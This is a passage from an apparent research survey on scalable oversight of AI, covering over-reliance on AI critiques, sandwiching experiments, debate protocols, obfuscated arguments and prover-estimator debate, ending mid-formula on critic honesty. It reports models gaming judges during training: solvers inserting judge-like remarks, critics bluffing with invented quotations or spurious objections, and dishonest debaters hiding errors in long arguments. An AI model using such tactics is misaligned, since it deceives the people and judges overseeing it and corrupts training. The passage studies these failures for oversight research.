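Precision and recall describe a critic's comments, but the training data contains the ratings people give after reading those comments. AI help can make these ratings more accurate on average but less accurate when the AI is wrong, because it can persuade people to accept its mistakes. Researchers call this over-reliance. It affects the cases where human judgement is needed, since a person who agrees with a correct AI verdict adds little that the developer couldn't have got by using the verdict directly.

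Raters can over-rely on a critic by marking down a good answer because of a false alarm, or by assuming that an answer is sound apart from the few small complaints they read. Critiques may also narrow what people look for, since raters who had them in the 2022 summary experiment seem to have written fewer criticisms of their own.

### What an average can hide

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, separated the questions an AI model got right from those it got wrong, and compared raters with and without help on each. They collected 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some asked whether an AI agent had deceived its manager, or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, while others tested facts and reasoning. The 416 raters, recruited online, gave 35,613 judgements, nine for each question. Three people answered each question alone,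 and three answered it with each of two kinds of help:

- Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed up to three candidate answers with a short argument for each. Raters saw them in random order, without Sonnet's ranking or confidence.
- Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the others to the rater. It then combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

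Neither kind of help in this experiment is a critique. A candidate answer, for example, gives the rater a conclusion to adopt, whereas a critique points out a flaw to check. Critiques might therefore lead to more or less over-reliance than the experiment found.

The team took the most common of the three answers in each condition. Accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks, so help seemed to make little difference. Sonnet by itself answered 65.3% of the questions correctly, and the results look very different when divided by whether it was right:

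| Questions | Share of all questions | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with candidate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 65.3% | 76.2% | 83.5% |
| Sonnet wrong | 34.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All | 100% | 62.5% | 61.7% |

The overall accuracies in the top row can be calculated as weighted averages of the other published figures. Without help, for example, 0.653 × 76.2% + 0.347 × 36.7% = 62.5%. With help, accuracy rose 7 points where Sonnet was right and fell 16 points where it was wrong, so overall accuracy dropped by less than one point.

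Raters working alone were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions, but on only 7.1% when they could see Sonnet's candidate answers. This reduces what a developer could gain by combining people and AI. Choosing the right answer whenever either Sonnet or the raters had it would give a score of 78.0% with unaided raters, but about 72.4% with aided ones.

Subtasks raised overall accuracy by two points. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the questions Gemini got right but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions it got wrong. A developer who looked only at the average would have adopted this kind of help without noticing that people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes.

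### How raters came to share the AI's mistakes

In one question, a trading agent had bought shares after receiving insider tips. In its report to its manager, the agent mentioned the tips but denied acting on them directly. According to the answer key, the report was not deceptive, because it disclosed the role the tips had played. All three unaided raters gave this answer. All three raters who saw Sonnet's arguments for both answers called the report deceptive, although they were less confident than the unaided raters.

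Raters often missed the right answer even when it was on the screen. In some cases, Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another candidate was right. Of the raters who chose a candidate in these cases, only 11% picked the right one on questions about deception, and only 16% on questions about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Raters could not see Sonnet's ranking, so the arguments themselves probably influenced their choices.

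When questions were split into subtasks, raters often had little to do except review Gemini's answers. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks. It split one comparison of two chatbot replies into which reply responded to the user with more empathy and which was better overall, and for both it chose the reply that the user had liked less. All three raters who were given this help accepted its choice, while the three unaided raters had all chosen the other reply. The subtasks made the judgement look carefully analysed, but both answers repeated the same preference.

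Raters with AI help were worse at rejecting detailed but unsafe plans for a household robot, though better at approving safe ones. Unaided raters rejected 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for raters given candidate answers and 84.9% for those given subtasks.

The results varied widely between datasets. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently. Candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions, on which Sonnet advised raters without access to web search.

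### Whether the help caused the change

Shi and colleagues do not claim that the help caused these differences. They collected each condition in a separate study, and their records do not show whether they assigned people at random. The groups also differed in size, with 11 people answering the robot questions without help and 43 answering them with subtasks. The team judged whether a model was right by its answers in a separate test, and those answers may have differed from the advice a rater saw. On the factual questions, for instance, the model could search the web in that test but not when it advised people.

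Small data-processing decisions also affected the results. On the cultural questions, the team's software at first discarded 25.8% of the unaided ratings because of how people had typed their answers, but only 0.08% of the ratings made with subtasks. Until the team corrected the problem, this difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset.

Still, a difference in ability between the groups would not easily explain the main result, because more able raters should do better on every kind of question. Raters with help did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as one would expect if the advice influenced them.

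### Larger gains in earlier experiments

Some earlier results were more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simple version of sandwiching, a type of experiment Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, and experts check the result only at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any human.

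This version used an answer key instead of experts. Participants chatted with an AI assistant made by Anthropic while they answered multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to read. Participants using the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it.

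The comparison with the model is the more informative result, because people can improve on their own score just by copying a better-informed assistant. To beat the assistant by 10 points, they must correct it on roughly 10% of the questions or more. In the 2026 study, the raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers corrected it on 7.1% of questions but were wrong on another 10.8% that it had got right, so they scored below the model.

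Several features of the 2022 experiment may have helped. Participants could question the assistant, ask for several answers and look for inconsistencies, which they could not do with a fixed panel of advice. The researchers also expected the assistant to know many facts but to be poor at combining them, which left people something to contribute. The experiment was small, with 100 questions and results from four people per task. The team excluded a fifth person from each task because that person scored higher without help than the model's best result.

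As models improve, people have less to add. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini on questions about science, facts, long texts and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the unaided raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

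Xu and colleagues then showed raters the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where it had little confidence. Raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller increase could easily have been chance. Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but the raters did not get worse where the model was wrong. With only 122 questions in the test, the result can't rule out either a moderate benefit or a small harm.

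Raters in this study tended to fixate on the first suggestion even when the second was right. Shi and colleagues later put the candidates in random order to reduce this problem, but still found fewer corrections.

Xu and colleagues also tried subtasks, which did not improve the detection of deception. For a conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI giving it was behaving suspiciously. A critic could similarly comment on the details of an answer and miss what the rater most needs to judge.

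### Evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which discusses critiques among other forms of help, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at the same company had tested which parts of an AI's output have this effect. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), they asked people to judge whether single sentences from the chatbot Gemini were accurate. This task resembles rating with critiques more than answering exam questions does, because people were checking a model's output for errors.

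An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted the most relevant evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Each group of about 72 raters saw different parts of this output. The main comparison used the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about, and its verdict was right on 60.5% of them.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
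|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is estimated from the other figures, since 0.605 × 86% + 0.395 × 45% gives the overall 69.8%. Jain and colleagues report that this fall was statistically significant. The full output helped most when the assistant was right but did great harm when it was wrong. Evidence alone also helped when the assistant was right, with no sign of harm when it was wrong. A quotation from a reliable website can be useful even if the assistant draws the wrong conclusion from it.

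The advantage of evidence over other kinds of help is less certain. Raters who saw only evidence were significantly more accurate than raters without help, but not than most of the other groups. One of those groups saw two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. These raters did about as well as raters without help, whether or not the assistant was right, and may have ignored the large amount of text.

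The results suggest that a critique should lead with something the rater can check, such as a quotation or a failing input. For the "/safedir" function, a critic could show that the path "/safedir_old/keys.txt" gets through and leave the rater to decide how much this matters. But a critic must choose which evidence to show, and it normally shows only evidence against the answer. Jain and colleagues do not separate cases where the assistant said the sentence had an error from cases where it said the sentence was correct, so their experiment does not show how people respond to one-sided criticism.

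People and AI did best when they handled different sentences. The assistant alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the majority vote of unaided people replaced its answers on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, and to 91.3% when people could see evidence. The team chose the cut-off for handing sentences to people using the same data on which it measured the gain, which may have made the gain look larger. The raters who saw evidence may also have had more practice.

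This division of labour depends on the AI's confidence being lower when it is likely to be wrong. Shi and colleagues tested 260 ways of choosing between a person's answer and a model's, using the confidence of one or both. On average, even the best rule for each was 0.3 points less accurate than always using the better of the two sources.

### Warnings, bonuses and practice

Warning people seems to do little to reduce over-reliance. Jain and colleagues told raters in several places that the assistant could be misleading and labelled its verdicts as possibly incorrect, but raters still over-relied on the full output. Showing the assistant's confidence beside its verdict did not prevent this either, even though the confidence scores were fairly accurate and were all low for these sentences.

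In another trial, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Among raters who worked without help, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the assistant got wrong, so it probably made them try harder. It did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts.

The best form of help also changed over time. In a later round, when many raters had more fact-checking experience, people without help were right on 74.1% of the difficult sentences, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and the full output, including confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Some raters differed between the rounds, so practice may not fully explain the change. Even so, help that works for beginners can evidently be useless or harmful for more skilled raters, so developers would need to keep testing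 it.

Another possible remedy is to ask people for their own judgement before they see any help. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of requirement reduced over-reliance on AI advice, but they did not test it themselves. Nor did Shi and colleagues, who recommend testing it, particularly on answers where the model is confident and wrong.

If raters judged each answer both before and after reading the critique, researchers could count how often critiques corrected or misled them. But critiques would save much less effort, because raters would first have to search the whole answer for flaws without help. A compromise would be to ask for a first judgement on only a random sample of answers.

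### When several raters read the same critique

Developers often collect several ratings of an answer because one person's mistakes may cancel out another's. This works less well if all the raters have read the same critique. If three raters each miss a flaw 30% of the time and their misses are independent, the majority misses it about 22% of the time. If they always miss it together because the critique omits it, the majority misses it 30% of the time, as often as a single rater would.

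A very small study of peer review is consistent with this concern. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, had ChatGPT 5.1 write a critique, without a score, of one paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected. Four people then rated the paper based on the critique. They could also look at the paper itself, and two did. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10, while the conference's four original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

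Wang and colleagues suggest that the long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored all four people near the borderline. Their scores were close to one another but not to ChatGPT's, which gave the paper an 8 when it scored its own critique. All four found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought the critique had improved the quality of their work. The narrower range of scores could be an improvement, a loss of independent judgement or chance, because the study used only one paper, had different people in each group and had no correct score for comparison.

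Combining several raters' judgements can still improve accuracy when they all see the same AI help. In a follow-up by Jain and colleagues, individual raters who saw the assistant's evidence were right on 75.1% of the difficult sentences, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%. The raters made different mistakes even though they had all seen the same evidence. Developers could preserve some of this variety by showing raters different critiques of the same answer, or by showing one rater no critique.

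### Whether assisted ratings train better models

Better ratings are meant to produce a better model, but most experiments on assisted rating have not tested whether they do. McAleese and colleagues did not train an assistant on ratings made with CriticGPT's help. Bowman and colleagues deliberately kept their model fixed and suggested that the answers people reached with its help could be used to train it later. Jain, Xu and Shi and their colleagues also measured human accuracy without training a model on the results.

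The full version of sandwiching would provide the missing test. Non-experts would train a model using any AI help they liked, and experts would compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision. To isolate the effect of critiques, researchers would also need a third model, trained on unaided ratings that took the same amount of human time. They would have to test all the models on tasks with known answers or have experts judge the outputs, because the original raters could miss the same flaws again.

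Related evidence suggests that more careful oversight can produce a better model. In the video-captioning project by Cen and colleagues, the trained model did better when a second person had checked the critiques and captions. However, humans wrote those critiques, so the result does not show what happens when people rely on AI-written critiques.

More accurate ratings on average might not produce a better trained model, because training is sensitive to which ratings are wrong as well as how many. For example, in Shi and colleagues' results, the share of judgements that were wrong fell from 37.5% without help to 35.5% with subtasks. But the published figures imply that the proportion of those wrong judgements that were on questions Gemini also got wrong rose from 62% to 81%.

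A reward model is most likely to learn shared mistakes like these. A critic built from the same model as the assistant in training is likely to miss some of the same mistakes as the assistant. Ratings made with that critic's help could be more accurate on average and still reward the assistant more often for mistakes that both models miss.

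## Debate between opposing models

If nothing answers a critique, a rater who doesn't notice that it is false can be misled. The risk is greatest when the critic finds fault with everything, as the one in the 2022 summary experiment probably would have. Debate adds a second model with an incentive to answer the critique.

### How a debate works

Irving and colleagues set out the basic protocol in 2018:

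1. Two models see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements for their own answer or against the other one.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. The verdict sets the reward. The game is zero-sum, which means that whatever one model gains, the other loses.

In a common variant, only one model (the defender) gives an answer, and the other (the challenger) argues against it. Suppose a programmer has repaired the earlier "/safedir" function so that it follows links and compares paths folder by folder, and the defender offers this version as safe. The challenger objects that a user could climb out of the folder by asking for "/safedir/../etc/passwd". A rater who read only this plausible objection might mark the function down. The defender replies that the function turns this path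 into "/etc/passwd" before checking it, so the request fails. The judge can run the function on that one path, see the error and reject the objection. Against the original, faulty function, the challenger could have won by naming "/safedir_old/keys.txt", because the defender would have had no true reply.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, the surest way to win is to say things that survive attack, so training should push both models towards honesty. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. People would not have to judge every debate, since a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts. Once trained, a model can also answer new questions without a debate.

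### What longer debates could settle in theory

A judge may need more than one objection and one reply to pick the better answer. In an example from Irving and colleagues, a person asks where to go on holiday. One model suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first model then points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The better choice seems to change with each statement, so a judge who stopped early could easily pick the wrong one.

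Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them, to show what longer debates could add. They replace the human judge with a fast but limited program, H, and let the debaters compute anything.

| Moves | What the judge does | In symbols | Problems it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | answers question q alone | H(q) | P |
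| 1 | checks an answer x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| 2 | checks an answer x against an objection y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| many | follows one line of argument to its end | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … | PSPACE |

P contains the problems a computer can solve in reasonable time, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in reasonable time. "Reasonable" means that the time or memory needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. An answer with one critique is a game of two moves, which is the third row of the table. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

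A debate over a count of prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a question it could not answer alone. Suppose the defender claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. It must then say how many lie in each half of the range. If it gives the true figure of 95 for the numbers below 500, it has to claim 75 for the upper half, which contains only 73. The challenger picks the upper half, the defender splits that half in turn, and after about ten halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and test whether one number is prime. For a range up to a billion billion, about 60 halvings would be enough.

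This works only if the challenger always knows which half contains the false count. The theorem guarantees this knowledge by assuming that debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy rather than a prediction about real models.

"AI safety via debate" reports one experiment, which used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only a few pixels of each picture, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could see the whole picture, so they had information that the judge lacked, as did the debaters in the most successful later experiments.

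### When the debaters can read a text and the judge cannot

The first tests on hard reading questions found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers about stories of around 5,000 words. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds with the story. Short quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

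The writers had not responded to one another, so the team added counter-arguments and a limit of five minutes per judgement in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Judges were right 72.2% of the time after reading both rounds of argument and 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

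Judges in both experiments could look at the story themselves, but those in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) could not. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could read the whole story and show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

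The team compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary RLHF, where a rater sees output from one model that may be misleading. A critic that attacks every answer is similar, since it has to argue for a falsehood whenever the answer is good.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran similar comparisons with models as debaters, using both people and models as judges. Guessing would give 50% in every row of this table:

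| Experiment | Debaters and consultants | Judges | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | people | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | people | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | people | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | language models | 54% | 76% |

In the second row, having an opponent didn't matter because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. When it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants were better at deception and fooled judges in 40% of the sessions where they had to defend a wrong answer. In 52% of the mistakes with human consultants, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, whereas an opponent in a debate can quote that evidence.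 The 2023 comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team introduced consultancy partway through and the participants changed over time.

Khan and colleagues also made their models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. Verdicts became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. In the debates, the extra persuasiveness helped models more when they defended the right answer. This directly supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least about stories in which a quotation can prove a point.

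In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model to win debates against itself. They also tried a "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer, without rebuttals.

| Questions | One consultant | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

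Debate outperformed a single consultant by nine points on both easy and hard questions. Most of that gain came from hearing both sides, since letting the debaters answer each other added only 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones.

### When the judge can see everything

A debater who has read a story the judge can't see can help just by finding the right sentence. But raters usually have the whole answer in front of them, so a critic has to help them check it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this second situation in 2024 on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes their results as weak or null where the judge had all the information.

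That study then looked for the conditions under which debate does help. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended it. A critic, which was free to agree, gave its own assessment, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The comparison condition had no critic. The scores give equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers.

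| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 (could be chance) |

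In the top three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, which is the more valuable improvement for training, while the share of right answers it rejected changed little.

In the bottom two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. These judges also did much less checking of their own after seeing the critic's opinion, which they treated as testimony to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, developers can use problems with known answers to test whether it spots errors better than the judge and whether the judge still checks the answers itself.

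### Judges who already have an opinion

Story questions also help experimenters because judges start with no view about the answer. Real raters often already have one. To study the effect of such prior views, Rahman and colleagues (2025) compared how debates on contested claims affected judges with mainstream and sceptical beliefs.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 507 human judgements. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known technologies, and about half the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

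The comparison is less impressive if one looks only at final scores. The published percentages imply groups of roughly 90 and 80 people, small enough that the gap between 57.6% and 48.8% could be chance. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. Majority votes did better, rising from 43.1% to 62.5%, as long as people voted independently, but letting them discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

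Debate helped some AI judges and hurt others. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

People also respond to how an argument is presented. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who had committed a crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated emphasis on an early point, without changing the facts of the story. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

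This probably overstates how much such tricks would gain in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, and they left the other side's speeches unchanged. The opponent therefore could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon, which is the protection debate is supposed to provide.

### Training with a critic as opponent

Most of these experiments tested whether debate helps a judge decide. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether debate achieves its original aim of producing a better model. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human rater. The team at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge never saw the answer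 key, which the team used only to measure the results.

In the ordinary version, the judge read only the solution. In the debate version, the model also acted as a critic, writing an objection to each solution. The judge voted eight times. If it accepted the solution in six of those votes, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or another participant. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then stayed near its peak. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

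The stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

In early trials, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was swayed by length. A 150-word limit fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. They also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026, solvers became more accurate while critics learned to win with spurious objections.

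### Obfuscated arguments

A false claim about primes loses because the challenger can always find the half that contains the error, but real debaters may not be able to. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), had people debate physics questions and kept changing the rules to block dishonest tactics. For example, debaters could use an ambiguous word and choose its meaning later, so a new rule let opponents question a saved copy of the debater that hadn't seen the rest of the argument. No rule change they tried stopped a dishonest debater from building a long argument with a mistake that neither side could find.

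Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that the argument must fail somewhere, but repeatedly identifying where as the ranges shrink would amount to finding a factor, which neither debater can do.

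The honest debater could probably win this debate by explaining that a primality test is much easier to check than a search for factors, but had no similar reply to the physics arguments. A dishonest debater builds such an argument by picking a supporting claim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then defending that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument contains several substantial falsehoods, and the dishonest debater doesn't know which claims are false.

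Honest and dishonest arguments can look the same to a judge. In both cases, one debater says a long chain of reasoning is sound, and the other says it must contain an error but can't point to it. If a dishonest argument has a thousand steps and one is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Distrusting all long arguments would not help, because true conclusions often need them. If an argument has a hundred steps that are each 99% certain, and their errors are independent, the chance that every step is correct is only about 37%.

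A critic, like a debater, may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is, so this problem limits critiques as well as debates. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only with arguments that are small enough to search for errors or robust enough to remain sound despite a few.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the challenger's job. It no longer has to find the false step and only has to give sensible probabilities. They call the challenger the estimator and the defender the prover. In outline, the debate goes like this:

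1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim in question is true. The prover earns a small starting reward that is larger when the estimate favours its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains the difference when it named the right direction and loses it when it named the wrong one.
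4. The prover picks a subclaim, and the process repeats with higher stakes.
5. The last claim is small enough for a person to judge, and that judgement takes the place of the estimator's next set of probabilities.

The prover and the estimator play a zero-sum game. Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten steps, all of them necessary, and exactly one is false, but neither model knows which. Under the older rules, the challenger had to pick the false step and would succeed one time in ten. If each step were split into ten more, it would succeed one time in a hundred.

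Under the new rules, the estimator gives each step a 90% probability of being true. The prover picks one step and challenges its estimate as too low. The prover gains 0.1 if the step is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. The average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the prover gains nothing on average by hiding the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always do this with only moderately more computation than the prover uses. The prover is then left mainly with the starting reward, which is proportional to how often its answers are right. In code review, the estimator could assign a low probability to any function that lacks convincing tests, without having to find a bug. The programmer would then have to supply the tests.

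The same caution can lead to the rejection of a correct argument. Even if all ten steps are true, the estimator may assign each a small probability of error, and these can add up to a large probability of error in the conclusion. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of error whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of error.

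- For a chain of ten necessary steps, ρ is 10, because a 1% doubt about each can put up to 10% doubt on the conclusion.
- For a conclusion drawn from the majority of many studies, two-thirds of which support it, ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

An honest prover needs to find only one stable argument for its answer. If every argument it can find is too unstable, it loses even though its answer is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety.

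Stability also affects how much computation the estimator may need. With d rounds of splitting, the protocol guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For three rounds, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. The estimator's errors must be smaller than this margin. Because the bound on its computation grows with the square of the required precision, raising ρ from 4 to 10 multiplies the bound by about 1,500. Each additional subclaim per round multiplies the bound by at least eight.

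The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, an error that three of the authors found and corrected in a revision dated July 2026. The corrected theorem is about idealised players. It does not show how many of the arguments people care about have a stable form, or whether ordinary training would produce an estimator with such well-judged probabilities.

### When a reply is worth its cost

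A critique requires one extra piece of text from a model and a few minutes of a rater's time. Debate adds at least one more piece of text, which did not help judges in several tests. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that judges did just as well without the rebuttals, when they saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement. Arnesen, Rein and Michael likewise found judges equally accurate after one turn of debate and after two.

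A reply from the solver is more useful when the judge can't check the criticism without help. Kenton and colleagues repeated their training experiment with a weakened judge, which could not reason in writing before its verdict and had to explain itself in under fifty words. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply kept the judge more accurate and brought the solver's accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge. The reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

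Debate also slows training. Half of each batch went to training the critic. The team also had to cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by three quarters to keep the two roles in balance.

Consultancy uses a single model but can take more of the judge's time. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human debates were 68% as long as human consultancies, because judges with one untrustworthy source kept asking for more evidence. A lone advocate is especially risky for people who have no view of their own. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when listeners were unsure to begin with, models were as persuasive arguing for falsehoods as for truths. False arguments were less persuasive than true ones only with people who were already confident of the truth.

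Still, a consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time is far less reliable than most assistants. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, people were right 60% of the time with no help and 78% of the time with such a consultant, whose quotations they could at least trust. Consultancy is a fairer comparison for debate when the model chooses which answer to defend, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. There, adding a critic improved on consultancy for three of five pairs of models.

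## Whether critiques stay honest under training

Training rewards a critic for the effect of its critiques, such as a rater's approval or a judge's vote. If a false or incomplete critique has the same effect as an honest one, training gives the critic no reason to be honest. An honest critique reports the flaws that the critic has detected and gives each its proper weight. Critiques can fall short of this in four ways:

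| Failure | What it could look like for the "/safedir" function |
|---|---|
| Alleging a flaw that is not there | The critic claims that typing ".." gets a user out of the folder. |
| Staying silent about a real flaw | The critic detects the problem with "/safedir_old" but approves the function. |
| Stressing small flaws to hide a large one | The critic makes three comments about documentation and none about "/safedir_old". |
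| Sharing the author's blind spot | Neither the model that wrote the function nor the critic thinks of similar folder names. |

A rater can test a critic's false claim that an output has a flaw, but has no claim to test if the critic leaves out a real flaw it found. Rewarding honesty would not remove a shared blind spot, because a critic that reports every flaw it detects is already honest.

### When a false criticism pays

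Suppose a critic earns 1 point when a rater accepts a criticism, loses c points when the rater rejects it, and earns nothing by staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, making the criticism earns an average of

p − c(1 − p)

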